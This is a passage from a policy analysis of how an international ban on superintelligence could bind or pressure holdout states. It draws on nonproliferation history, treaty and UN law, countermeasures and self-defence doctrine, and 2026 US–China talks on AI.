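Syria also stayed out of the Chemical Weapons Convention, despite sixteen years of trade limits. It joined in 2013 to avoid threatened US air strikes, within weeks of a sarin attack near Damascus. Inspectors then supervised the destruction of about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but international investigators later found that Syrian forces had used chemical weapons again after joining.

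### India's nuclear exemption

India is also the best-known case of a state that stayed out of a treaty and still got the benefit meant for members. In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which exporting countries had formed in response to India's 1974 test, agreed to let its members sell India reactors and fuel without requiring it to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty or give up its weapons.

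India did make some concessions. It placed 14 of its 22 power reactors under inspection, promised to continue its pause in nuclear testing and tightened its export controls. Supporters of the deal argued that a partial commitment from a responsible country was better than none. Critics replied that importing fuel for the inspected reactors would free India's own uranium for bombs.

The exemption also affected other states. Pakistan wanted one too but did not get it. China agreed to build Pakistan more reactors despite the group's rules, claiming that an earlier agreement covered them. From 2009 Pakistan blocked talks on a treaty to end production of material for nuclear weapons, partly because of the deal with India.

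A superintelligence coalition would face the same temptation to exempt a large, friendly holdout. American companies would want to sell it chips, and some diplomats would see an exemption as a first step toward membership. But every other member would learn from the exemption that a sufficiently important country can get the chips without accepting the limits.

### Promises of protection in Libya and Ukraine

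In December 2003 Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, agreed to give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. The United States lifted most of its sanctions the next year. In 2011 NATO aircraft attacked Gaddafi's forces during an uprising, and rebels killed him that October. Before his death, North Korea's foreign ministry had said that the 2003 deal was a trick to disarm Libya before attacking it. Nobody had promised to protect Gaddafi from his own people, and he had been years away from a bomb, but these facts may not reassure rulers who fear a similar end.

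Ukraine inherited about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads from the Soviet Union, though Moscow controlled the codes to launch them. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give them up, and Russia, the United States and Britain explicitly promised to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. The United States and Britain did not go to war for Ukraine, which they had not promised to do.

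A state that joined a superintelligence ban would be less exposed than Ukraine was, because it would keep its existing weapons and give up only something nobody has built yet. But the guarantor may again be the country a member fears most. A Chinese promise to respect India's border would not reassure India much, and Taiwan would have even less reason to trust a Chinese promise.

### What to offer a state that wants superintelligence

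A country that gave up CFCs could still keep its food cold with other chemicals. A government that wants superintelligence to outdo its rivals has no such substitute, because the coalition would offer the same existing AI to everyone. Offers of more computing power or lower tariffs would mostly attract governments that were never likely to be dangerous.

Proof that its rivals have stopped might be worth more to such a government. In the participation example, a government that was certain a rival would build superintelligence had more to gain from building it first, and credible evidence that the rival would not build it should remove that extra gain. The coalition can also keep this evidence from outsiders. It could show inspection reports only to members, or let Indian inspectors into Chinese data centres on the same terms as Chinese inspectors in India. Equal access would partly answer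 India's complaint about unequal rules. But China and the United States would risk exposing secrets to more countries, and MIRI's draft does not offer other members this access.

Any offer to holdouts also gives states a reason to wait. The parties to the Montreal Protocol set aside extra money for India and China after both had refused to join. In 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the next year the United States promised it fuel oil and two power reactors in return for freezing its plutonium production. The freeze lasted eight years, but North Korea meanwhile secretly pursued uranium enrichment, and nobody finished the reactors.

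A coalition could discourage states from holding out for better terms by publishing one set of terms for everyone and reducing the benefits for states that join late. It could safely stick to those terms with most countries. But a holdout with thousands of chips would know that the coalition had to choose between offering more and accepting a risk that its members consider intolerable.

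## Whether international law lets a ban bind states that never agreed

Treaty law does not bind a state to a ban it refuses to join. Under Article 34 of the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a treaty gives a third state, meaning one that is not a party, neither duties nor rights unless that state agrees. A third state can take on a duty only by accepting it expressly in writing, so silence during the negotiations does not count as acceptance. The United States, India and France never ratified the convention, but the rule is older than the convention and applies to them anyway. *Article 34*, a chapter in a scholarly commentary, bases the rule on the sovereignty and independence of states but adds that it is not absolute.

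This rule limits the first article of MIRI's draft, which reserves potentially dangerous AI hardware for parties. The earlier version on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website denies such hardware to outsiders "for the safety of the Parties and of all life on Earth". Neither text legally obliges a holdout to hand over any chips. A member can still apply its own laws on its own territory, so it may inspect a data centre in Ohio or Shenzhen even if an Indian company owns the chips. The website's writers say they are "not well-versed in international law" and want experts to review the text.

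A state that joins and later leaves is in a weaker legal position than one that never joined. Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention, leaving a treaty ends a state's future duties but does not cancel obligations that arose earlier. If a departing state kept its chips through the 12-month notice period, it broke the treaty while still bound, and the others could respond to that breach afterwards. The earlier version of the draft also leaves former members open to protective actions. That clause is more doubtful, because a state that once agreed to let others attack it can probably withdraw that consent.

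The coalition can't solve the problem by using military threats to make a state sign. Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if it was obtained by threatening or using force in violation of the UN Charter. If a holdout joined only because the coalition was about to bomb it, its next government could declare the signature void. Economic pressure doesn't void a treaty. Some developing countries wanted the article to cover it, but the conference that wrote the convention adopted only a separate declaration condemning such pressure.

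In 2013, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention under threat of American air strikes. Less than two weeks later, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up its chemical weapons, so its duty to do so no longer depended only on the treaty.

### What the Security Council could order

The Security Council could impose a ban on holdouts without breaking the third-state rule, because the UN's 193 member states agreed to carry out its decisions when they joined (Article 25 of the UN Charter). The council must first find a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression (Article 39). It can then order members to cut trade and communications with a state (Article 41) or authorise military force (Article 42).

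Article 103 of the UN Charter places Charter duties above those in any other treaty. In 1992 Libya claimed that an aviation treaty let it try two men suspected of bombing an American airliner over Lockerbie in Scotland. The Security Council ordered Libya to surrender them, and the International Court of Justice (ICJ) refused to shield Libya from that order while the case continued, because under Article 103 the order took priority over the treaty.

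The UN Security Council could probably treat superintelligence as a threat to the peace. The UN Charter does not define the phrase, and in 2014 the council applied it to the Ebola epidemic in West Africa.

In October 2006 the UN Security Council ordered North Korea, which said it had left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, to abandon its nuclear weapons and act as the treaty requires of its parties. After India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, the council only urged them to stop their weapons programmes and join the treaty, and neither country did. A state that refused to join a superintelligence ban could also expect to be urged rather than ordered if it had powerful allies.

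Two resolutions went further and made general rules for every state, with no expiry date. Resolution 1373, adopted 17 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, requires all governments to make financing terrorism a crime and to freeze terrorists' assets. It took much of its content from a treaty that only four states had ratified. Resolution 1540, from 2004, requires all governments to use criminal laws and export controls to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other private groups.

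Both resolutions passed unanimously, but several states objected to the second. Pakistan, then a council member, voted in favour but argued that the council could not legislate for the world. India said it would not accept obligations from treaties it had not signed. On this view, the Charter gave the council powers to deal with particular crises, and 15 governments should not use them to write permanent laws for everyone else. The council's defenders reply that negotiating a treaty takes years and still leaves gaps where the danger is greatest. States have mostly complied with the two resolutions, or at least reported that they were trying to, so the precedent for general rules is fairly strong.

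A Security Council resolution modelled on Resolution 1540 could order every government to outlaw private training runs above 10^24 FLOP. This would cover most frontier projects, because companies run them. But Resolution 1540 exempts anyone acting under a state's lawful authority. If a new resolution copied that wording, a holdout could nationalise its leading AI company, or perhaps just license it, and continue training. The council would have to forbid governments' own projects too, which is a much bigger demand.

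The greater obstacle is the veto. A resolution needs nine of the council's 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) can block it. A permanent member must abstain when the council recommends a peaceful settlement of its own dispute, but it may veto sanctions or force against itself. All five could therefore stay outside the ban without facing either from the council, and they can protect other states too. The United States has used its veto dozens of times for Israel, and Russia's protection of North Korea and Iran, described earlier, shows that it will do the same for its partners.

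To avoid a veto in the Security Council, a US–China coalition would have to win over Russia, Britain and France, or at least persuade them to abstain. Under the middle-power plan, the most likely holdouts have vetoes. The General Assembly, where nobody has a veto, can recommend a ban but cannot impose one.

Once a resolution had passed, however, the veto would help the ban, because repealing it would also need nine votes and no veto. Suppose all five permanent members agreed to a permanent prohibition in the months after a frightening accident. If a later American president regretted it, China alone could keep it in force by vetoing repeal. The United States could break the rule, but it could not withdraw by giving 12 months' notice, as MIRI's draft would allow. A brief agreement might therefore create a lasting legal duty, provided that nobody insisted on an expiry date.

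### How custom could reach a holdout

Customary law binds states without a treaty. A rule becomes custom when states generally follow it because they believe the law requires it. Article 38 of the Vienna Convention allows a treaty's rule to become binding in this way on states that never joined it.

In the leading case, Denmark and the Netherlands argued that a treaty's method for dividing the seabed bound West Germany, which had signed the treaty but not ratified it. The ICJ disagreed in 1969. It said that custom could form quickly, but only through extensive and nearly uniform practice that included the states whose interests the rule specially affected. For superintelligence, those states would surely include any country with enough chips to build it. Even if a hundred states without those chips refrained from building it, their restraint would be weak evidence of a customary ban.

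A state can also avoid being bound by a new customary rule if it objects clearly and consistently while the rule is forming, which makes it a "persistent objector". The ICJ accepted in 1951 that a ten-mile limit on certain claims to coastal waters could not apply to Norway, because Norway had always opposed it. When other states adopted the nuclear weapons ban in 2017, the United States, Britain and France likewise said they would not accept any claim that it contributed to customary law. Kratsios's statement that the United States "totally rejects" global control of superintelligence could serve a similar purpose, although no specific rule exists yet.

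A state can't exempt itself from a peremptory norm by persistently objecting to it. Peremptory norms, such as the bans on genocide, slavery and aggression, are rules so fundamental that no treaty may set them aside. Under the Vienna Convention, new ones can emerge, but only if "the international community of States as a whole" accepts them. If a ban on superintelligence had that much support, few states would still be refusing it.

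### The duty to prevent harm

Under an older custom that already applies to every state, a state may not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. In 1941 an international tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a smelter that damaged crops and forests in Washington state. The ICJ stated the rule in 1949, when it found Albania liable after mines in Albanian waters killed 44 British sailors, because Albania must have known about the mines and gave no warning.

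In July 2025 the ICJ, the United Nations' main court, said that the related duty to prevent environmental harm applies to climate change. It said the duty covers global risks as well as pollution that crosses a particular border, and binds states outside the climate treaties. A non-party may meet the duty by cooperating as a party would. A non-party that does not cooperate in this way has "the full burden of demonstrating" that its policies comply.

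IISD's *Summary report, 23 July 2025* (2025) notes that the finding matters when countries leave the climate treaties, as the United States did with the Paris Agreement. The opinion is not legally binding, but all 15 judges adopted it, and Norton Rose Fulbright's *The International Court of Justice confirms the obligations and consequences* says it carries substantial legal and political weight.

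The burden of proof would help a coalition if a court applied the same reasoning to AI, because a coalition usually can't see what is happening inside a holdout's data centres. A holdout that had to show its work was safe would have to disclose much of what inspectors wanted to know. But the court was writing about treaties that almost every state had joined, and it used them as evidence of what careful states do. A superintelligence ban with 30 members would be much weaker evidence.

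A state can meet this duty even if harm occurs, as long as it took proper care. A careful government would pass laws on dangerous training runs, enforce them against private companies, and study the risks before work began. It would also warn other states of serious dangers and consult them. The ICJ added that a state may not ignore plausible signs of danger just because the science is uncertain. A government that let a company automate its AI research without oversight would struggle to show that it had met the duty.

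The duty sets no limit on training runs, gives inspectors no right of entry, and does not clearly forbid superintelligence. Suppose a holdout publishes a risk assessment, hires outside evaluators, consults its neighbours and then starts a training run a thousand times the limit in MIRI's draft. It can argue that it used every reasonable means to prevent harm. Advocates of a ban would answer that nobody knows how to make such a system safe, so the only reasonable way to prevent harm is not to build it.

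The ICJ's reasoning gives that answer some support, because the court said the required care rises with both the probability and the seriousness of the harm. At the 10% chance of extinction that many experts accept, the expected number of deaths is over 800 million. But the court set a strict standard for climate change partly because the science was beyond dispute. It relied on decades of reports from the UN's climate panel, whereas experts on AI still disagree about whether the danger exists. A consensus report from the UN's new scientific panel on AI could therefore have legal as well as political effects.

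It is also uncertain how far the duty extends beyond the environment. The Albanian case involved naval mines, so the principle is broader than pollution, but the detailed rules on risk assessment and consultation come from disputes over rivers, factories and the climate. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) avoids this problem by relying on human rights law. It argues that governments must protect people from any threat to life, including an AI that has escaped human control, and that this duty covers people in other countries. However, the United States has long denied that the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights applies outside its territory, and China has not ratified it.

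Even a clear duty would be hard to enforce in court. The ICJ can decide a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and the United States, China and Russia have not accepted it for disputes in general. The General Assembly can ask for an advisory opinion without their consent, but the court's opinion on climate change took almost 28 months. The imagined holdout with 20,000 H100-equivalents could finish a training run a thousand times above the draft's limit in 19 months.

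The ICJ also said that states must cooperate to protect the climate, although they need not conclude treaties. If a similar duty applies to AI, a government may reject the ban but should not refuse to discuss the danger.

### Measures that need no consent

The coalition can impose many of its penalties even if the holdout has broken no law. States may refuse visas, end aid and close their embassies as they like. They may also stop trading with a country unless a treaty obliges them to continue, as the ICJ confirmed in Nicaragua v. United States in 1986.

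Nearly every likely holdout does have such a treaty, because it belongs to the World Trade Organization (WTO). WTO rules generally forbid export bans and require members to treat one another's goods equally. A chip embargo against outsiders would break both rules, and a tariff charged only on outsiders' goods would break the rule on equal treatment.

Under an exception to WTO rules, a member may take action that it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests in wartime or another "emergency in international relations". The United States says that each government decides for itself whether the exception applies. A WTO panel rejected that view in 2019, in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia. It ruled that panels can check whether an emergency exists, though Russia won because relations between the two countries had plainly broken down. A dangerous training run might count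 as an emergency, but peacefully declining to sign a treaty probably would not, so an embargo imposed at that stage would be harder to defend. The draft's control on 28-nanometre chips would also be harder to defend, because it covers ordinary phones.

In practice, these rules would not stop a coalition. The WTO's appeal body has lacked enough judges to hear cases since December 2019, so a government that loses a case can keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing it. China complained to the WTO about the American chip controls in December 2022, but the controls stayed in force. A Security Council resolution would remove the legal conflict too, because trade law has a separate exception for measures that carry out duties under the UN Charter.

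Countermeasures go further, allowing a wronged state to suspend some of its own obligations to the wrongdoer until the wrong stops. It might, for example, freeze the other government's property, which would normally be illegal. The response must be proportionate and, where possible, reversible, and it cannot involve military force. The wronged state should usually first demand that the wrong stop and offer to negotiate, though it may take urgent steps to protect its rights.

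Countermeasures are lawful only in response to an earlier wrongful act, and refusing to join a ban is not one. The coalition could point to a broken promise if a party cheated or a former member kept its chips. But it would have to prove that a state that never joined had breached the duty to prevent harm, and the doubts described above would apply.

It is also unsettled whether countries that have not been specifically injured may take countermeasures on behalf of everyone. Western governments did something similar when they froze Russia's reserves after the invasion of Ukraine. Every state could claim that superintelligence puts it at risk, so this may be the smaller difficulty.

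The law of countermeasures could justify some kinds of sabotage. A cyberattack that corrupted a training run without physical damage might not count as a use of force, though states disagree about what does. One that destroyed the chips would look much more like a use of force, as Stuxnet did when it wrecked Iran's centrifuges.

Coalition members could prosecute their own citizens who work for a holdout. International law lets a state punish its citizens for what they do abroad, and the Chemical Weapons Convention requires its parties to do so for chemical weapons offences. If the United States joined a ban with a similar clause, the clause would cover an American engineer working in a holdout's laboratory. But American police could not arrest her there without the holdout's permission, and the holdout might give her citizenship and refuse to extradite her.

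States may also prosecute foreigners for some acts abroad that threaten their security, such as forging their currency. Members could try to extend this power to the holdout's researchers and arrest them when they travel. Many governments would object to such a broad reading, and it would not stop researchers who stayed at home.

### Attacking before an armed attack

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids the threat or use of force against another state. Apart from action that the Security Council authorises, the main exception is self-defence "if an armed attack occurs" (Article 51). Article XII of MIRI's draft relies on this exception and says that the scale and speed of the threat may make pre-emptive action necessary for self-defence.

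Many lawyers accept that a state may strike first if an attack is about to happen. They usually cite the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that British forces burned on the United States side of the border in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, later wrote that such an act required a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Other lawyers read Article 51 of the UN Charter literally and think a state may respond only once the attack has begun.

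Training an AI model doesn't fit either reading well. A company that runs chips in its own country is not attacking anyone, even if the resulting model later kills people everywhere. Its government may sincerely expect the model to be safe. The ICJ has treated armed attacks as among the gravest uses of force and held that even arming another country's rebels is not an armed attack.

The closest precedent also goes against the draft. Israel said it acted in self-defence when it destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, but the Security Council unanimously condemned the raid in Resolution 487 as a clear violation of the UN Charter and said Iraq was entitled to redress.

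A coalition could still argue that its use of force differed from Israel's raid. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections, as the resolution noted, while an AI holdout would probably have refused them. The American ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, told the council that her government thought the raid illegal only because Israel had not exhausted peaceful means. A coalition that had spent months offering inspections and chips could argue that it had exhausted those means.

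Later reactions were milder, but they are weak evidence that states have accepted preventive attacks as lawful. The council said nothing about Israel's 2007 strike in Syria. After bombing Iran in June 2025, the United States told the council that it had acted in collective self-defence with Israel. Many governments called the strikes illegal, but an American veto would have stopped any resolution against them.

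Scher and colleagues list the strikes on Iran as a precedent, along with Stuxnet, UN sanctions and the 1998 US and British bombing of Iraq after a dispute over inspections. Only the sanctions had clear authority from the Security Council. The United States and Britain claimed that earlier resolutions allowed the bombing, but Russia and China disagreed. These examples show what powerful states will do, and Scher and colleagues themselves say that states protect their security regardless of precedent.

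A better argument for the draft is that some lawyers would judge whether a threat is imminent partly by whether the defender will have another chance to stop it. If nobody can stop a superintelligence once it exists, the last chance comes before it has harmed anyone. The ICJ accepted something similar in a 1997 dispute over a dam, when it said that a distant peril can be imminent if it is certain and inevitable. In 1996 it declined to rule out using nuclear weapons when a state's survival was at stake, so judges may hesitate to say that the law requires a state to accept its own destruction.

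But the dam case had nothing to do with military force, and few experts think that catastrophe from AI is certain. Any state could also make the timing argument. Russia could use it today to justify attacking American data centres by saying that it feared American AI. In 2004 a panel of senior figures appointed by the UN secretary-general considered preventive force and concluded that a state with good evidence for using it should take that evidence to the Security Council. But the holdout or its protector may have a veto there. A coalition might decide to act anyway and accept that it was breaking the law.

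The parties' promise not to treat one another's protective actions as aggression cannot take away the holdout's rights. The holdout could still defend itself, ask other countries to help, and demand compensation. If a protective action was aggression, the promise would have no legal force even among the parties, because Article 53 of the Vienna Convention voids any treaty that conflicts with a peremptory norm.

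The promise could also conflict with a state's duties to its allies. Suppose Germany joined the ban, France did not, and the United States attacked a French data centre. Germany would have promised the United States not to treat the attack as aggression, although the NATO treaty commits it to help defend France. The NATO treaty also bars members from making agreements that conflict with it. Under the Vienna Convention, the NATO treaty would take priority between Germany and France because both have joined it.

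Scher and colleagues admit that an agreement could leave protective actions unmentioned, as similar agreements often do. Their draft spells out these actions to make the threat clearer and to limit misuse. An agreement that omitted them would be easier to defend in law, but it might deter a holdout less and would lose the draft's rules against annexation and regime change.

### Taiwan

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, but it could not sign the ban as a state beside China. Beijing claims the island as its territory and took over China's seat at the UN in 1971. It might even say that its own signature covered Taiwan, since a treaty normally applies to all of a party's territory. Nuclear inspections offer a precedent for including Taiwan another way. Taiwan's government ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970 and still considers itself bound by it. The International Atomic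 Energy Agency has kept inspecting Taiwan's nuclear sites under a three-way agreement with Taiwan and the United States, which Beijing tolerates because nobody has to call Taiwan a state. A similar agreement could place inspectors in TSMC's factories. They would have to come from an international agency, because Taiwan would be unlikely to admit the Chinese inspectors that MIRI's draft provides for. The agreement would also need to rule out protective actions against Taiwan, or China could use a disputed chip shipment as an excuse to attack. Even under nuclear inspections, Taiwan secretly worked toward a bomb until American pressure ended the effort in 1988.

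### The routes compared

| Route | Whom it binds | What it permits | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ban itself | parties, and outsiders that accept a duty in writing | inspections, limits on chips and research | a holdout's refusal |
| Security Council resolution | all UN members | embargoes, compulsory limits, authorised force | the veto |
| New custom against superintelligence | all states except persistent objectors | countermeasures after a breach | needs the practice of states able to build it |
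| Existing duty to prevent harm | all states | demands for risk assessment and consultation, countermeasures after a breach | requires care, and may not forbid development |
| Peremptory norm | all states, including objectors | voids any treaty that conflicts with it | near-universal acceptance |
| Refusing trade, visas or rented computing | nobody | denial of chips and services | trade treaties, though the security exception may apply |
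| Countermeasures | states that have already broken a duty | asset freezes, perhaps non-destructive sabotage | staying out of a treaty is not a breach |
| Criminal law | members' own citizens, and perhaps some foreigners | prosecution for work done abroad | no power to arrest people in the holdout |
| Self-defence | nobody | necessary and proportionate force | training a model is not an armed attack |

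## Whether the United States and China would enforce together

International law gives a coalition little power over states that never agreed to a ban, so enforcement would depend on what the strongest governments were willing to do. The view that a coalition could enforce the ban assumes that the United States and China, though rivals, would both restrain other states, including their own allies. The best precedent is how the United States and the Soviet Union worked to limit the spread of nuclear weapons during the Cold War.

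### How two enemies policed the bomb

In the early 1960s the Soviet government feared that West Germany would get nuclear weapons. The United States had proposed a fleet of nuclear-armed ships with crews from several NATO countries, including West Germany. It dropped that plan, and in August 1967 the two governments presented identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) to a conference they co-chaired in Geneva.

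The United States and the Soviet Union both pressed their own allies to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States pushed West Germany, which signed in 1969 but did not ratify until 1975. In 1985 the Soviet Union persuaded North Korea to join by promising it power reactors.

After India's nuclear test in 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union met privately in London with Britain, Canada, France, Japan and West Germany to agree on rules for nuclear exports. The Soviet Union was willing to require buyers to open all their nuclear facilities to inspectors, but France and West Germany, both American allies, were not. West Germany had just agreed to sell Brazil the technology to enrich uranium and extract plutonium, and it kept to the deal despite American objections. The suppliers did not adopt the stricter rule until 1992.

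In August 1977, the Soviet Union told the United States that a Soviet satellite had photographed what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa's Kalahari Desert. American intelligence confirmed the find. The United States, France and other Western governments pressed South Africa, which promised within weeks not to test.

The United States had acted on information from the Soviet Union, its enemy, against an anti-communist government. The pressure stopped the nuclear test, but South Africa went on to build six bombs, which it dismantled around 1990. The Soviet Union also sacrificed nothing by sharing the information, because it was already hostile to the South African government.

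### Why rivals might collude

Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argue that US-Soviet cooperation was the basis of the whole regime. Most states complied with the treaty voluntarily because its terms were good for them, and the superpowers colluded to coerce the rest. Each needed the other's help to share the burden and to avoid being exploited. If Washington alone punished its allies for seeking the bomb, it would lose their goodwill while Moscow kept that of its own allies.

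A made-up example, not taken from their paper, shows the difficulty. Suppose each superpower has one client state that wants the bomb. Stopping either client is worth 2 to each superpower, but a superpower that disciplines its client loses 3 in trade, military bases and goodwill. The table gives the American result first and the Soviet result second.

| | Soviet Union disciplines its client | Soviet Union spares its client |
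|---|---|---|
| United States disciplines its client | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| United States spares its client | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Each superpower does better by sparing its client, whatever the other does, so both clients get the bomb. The superpowers can avoid this outcome if they expect more cases like it. A superpower gains 1 each time it keeps the bargain, but if it cheats it gains 2 once and nothing afterwards, because the other stops cooperating. If the chance of another case after each one is p, keeping the bargain brings an expected total of 1 ÷ (1 − p), which is more than the 2 from cheating when p is above one half.

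If disciplining a client lowered a superpower's payoff by more than 4, joint enforcement would leave both superpowers worse off even if they trusted each other completely. Coe and Vaynman therefore argue that the superpowers can bear the burden of coercion only if most states comply without it.

They trace the collusion to the superpowers' early experience of allies with nuclear weapons. France built its own bomb and left NATO's military command in 1966, and China became a nuclear-armed enemy of the Soviet Union. Their theory predicts that rivals will work together once both have learned that an ally's weapon can be a problem for them too. They found support for its predictions in data on how the superpowers reacted to states that refused to join the treaty or broke it.

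In *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux, 2017), a collection of reviews by historians and political scientists, Leopoldo Nuti disputes this explanation and gives more weight to Soviet fears about West Germany. He also thinks the superpowers reached agreement because the Soviet Union was catching up in nuclear strength, which left each able to destroy the other. If he is right, the present gap in AI is a bad sign for a ban. The United States has about five times China's computing capacity, and its leaders may see little reason to stop while they are ahead.

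Superintelligence could change the numbers in the example a great deal. If both leaders valued stopping a project at 4 instead of 2, each would discipline their own client even if the other did nothing. A leader who feared extinction would value it far more, but one who expected an ally's superintelligence to be safe and friendly might not want to stop it at all. Repetition would also help less, because a client that won lasting dominance for its patron would leave no later round in which to punish the cheating.

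The founders of a superintelligence ban would have to trust each other before they could restrain other states, because they would have to stop their own projects. The United States and the Soviet Union did not need that trust to restrain other states' nuclear programs, because they kept their own weapons.

### The friends they spared

The superpowers' cooperation against the spread of nuclear weapons had large exceptions. In 1969 President Nixon and Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, reached an unwritten understanding that Israel would neither test nor announce its nuclear weapons. The United States stopped pressing Israel to join the NPT and ended its visits to the Dimona reactor.

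Pakistan got similar treatment for a while. The United States cut off aid in April 1979 because Pakistan was secretly building an enrichment plant, but the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, and the United States then needed Pakistan's help to arm the Afghan resistance. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, said the United States still objected to the nuclear programme but "will now set that aside for the time being", as Hal Brands recalls in the forum that Maddux introduced.

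Congress approved a six-year aid package for Pakistan worth $3.2 billion. From 1985 a new law required the president to certify each year that Pakistan did not have a nuclear device, and Presidents Reagan and Bush kept doing so. Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989, and Washington then needed Pakistan much less. In October 1990 Bush declined to certify, and most aid stopped, although Pakistan's programme had not suddenly become more dangerous that year.

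China actively helped Pakistan's nuclear programme. According to later accounts by Abdul Qadeer Khan and Western officials, it gave Pakistan a bomb design and enough weapons-grade uranium for two bombs in the early 1980s. China had not yet joined the NPT, and it saw Pakistan as a counterweight to India. In the mid-1990s, after China had joined, a Chinese state company sold Pakistan magnets for its centrifuges.

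The American record is better than these cases suggest. Washington forced South Korea and Taiwan to give up their weapons programmes, although both were allies. In the same forum, Brands thinks American pressure also helped keep South Africa from revealing its weapons and may have kept Israel from doing so. An undeclared bomb probably provokes a country's neighbours less than a tested one. Such partial success would not be enough for a superintelligence ban, because a secret project could lose control of its AI just as easily as a public one.

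### Whom each might protect over AI

The United States would have more friends to discipline than China would. The table of important states in the first section lists nine countries or groups besides the two founders. Seven of them are American allies or partners: the EU states, Britain, India, Israel, the Gulf states, Japan and South Korea. The other two, Russia and North Korea, are closer to China.

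Israel is the state most likely to get American protection, given that the United States has already made an exception for its nuclear weapons. It also has strong support in Congress and a good AI industry. The United Arab Emirates would be another difficult case, because American companies are putting so much money and hardware there. Washington might decide that inspections were unnecessary because it believed American operators could shut down the chips at any time.

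President Trump may reduce this problem for other reasons. On 20 November 2026 he said that he would not let American companies build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). If he follows through, fewer chips will end up in countries that might later become holdouts. But this policy would conflict with the huge data-centre complex that American companies are helping to build in Abu Dhabi.

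China would find it hardest to act against Russia, its largest neighbour and its main partner in resisting American power. Russia has few AI chips, so China could do most of what the coalition needed by refusing to supply it with any. That would be much easier for Beijing than joining an attack on a Russian data centre. Pakistan has little computing capacity and would be a minor problem unless China gave it more.

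The best evidence that China can turn against a partner is that it voted for severe UN sanctions on North Korea in 2017. But in May 2022, after North Korea had resumed testing long-range missiles, China and Russia vetoed an American proposal to tighten the sanctions.

Joint enforcement could also conflict with China's efforts to win over other countries. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes China as courting the rest of the world with open-source AI. If American chip controls led a government to look for another supplier, China would have to turn away a customer it had been trying to win. Competition between suppliers undermined nuclear controls too, because a buyer refused by one could try another.

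Either the United States or China could shield a partner from enforcement without admitting it. It could accept the partner's claim that 10,000 chips were for weather forecasting, or keep asking for better evidence until a training run had finished. The other country would then have to decide whether this was honest caution or cheating, and whether to shield a partner of its own in return.

### From Washington to Shenzhen

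The two governments began talking seriously about AI in the autumn of 2026, but neither wanted to slow its development. China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, responded on 14 September to calls for a slowdown from the heads of American AI companies. He said that fear-mongering and confrontation would disrupt the governance of AI and were in nobody's interest, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). The state-backed Global Times called the appeal by Anthropic's Dario Amodei an attempt to hold back China's AI industry. Trump dismissed the fears as a "hoax" the same day, according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*.

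Xi Jinping took a softer line when he visited the White House ten days later. He urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted new limits, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). On 25 September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China on the risks and benefits of AI in general, and a channel for reporting AI incidents.

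Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained what kind of incident would justify using the two countries' incident channel. Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that Michael Kratsios, who had just rejected global control of AI at the United Nations, said dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

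On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to use the talks to share ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping humans in command. He also said the two governments should have no illusions about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Five days later the State Department announced that ten members of Pax Silica had signed the San Francisco Declaration. Pax Silica is an American-led group, launched in December 2025, that tries to make technology supply chains less dependent on suppliers who could exploit that dependence for political pressure. The signatories were the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Besides their promise to fight theft and smuggling,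 they agreed to coordinate against economic coercion and to protect the ports, power systems and networks that AI depends on.

The State Department had said when the group began that it was not meant to isolate any country. Beijing was unconvinced, and foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said China opposed dividing countries by ideology or forming closed, exclusive groups, VOA reported.

Pax Silica could be useful to a future ban because its members would already be used to tracking sensitive goods together. But the United States now uses such cooperation mainly against China. Washington would have to let China help run a group that keeps technology from it, and members such as India and Japan joined partly because they distrust China.

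Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff (2026), citing Xinhua, reported that Xi said the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. The next day, Bessent told an interviewer the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI.

It is unclear how firm that agreement is. No written statement from the meeting included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned human control of AI but no limits on military systems. It adds that President Biden and Xi made a narrower pledge in 2024, to leave decisions about using nuclear weapons to humans.

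Trump also announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but gave no details. He had previously argued that regulation would help China win, so this was a change of tone, but it did not amount to support for a ban. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) quotes him as accepting reasonable rules but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". A ban on superintelligence would destroy trillions of dollars of the value investors place on several American companies.

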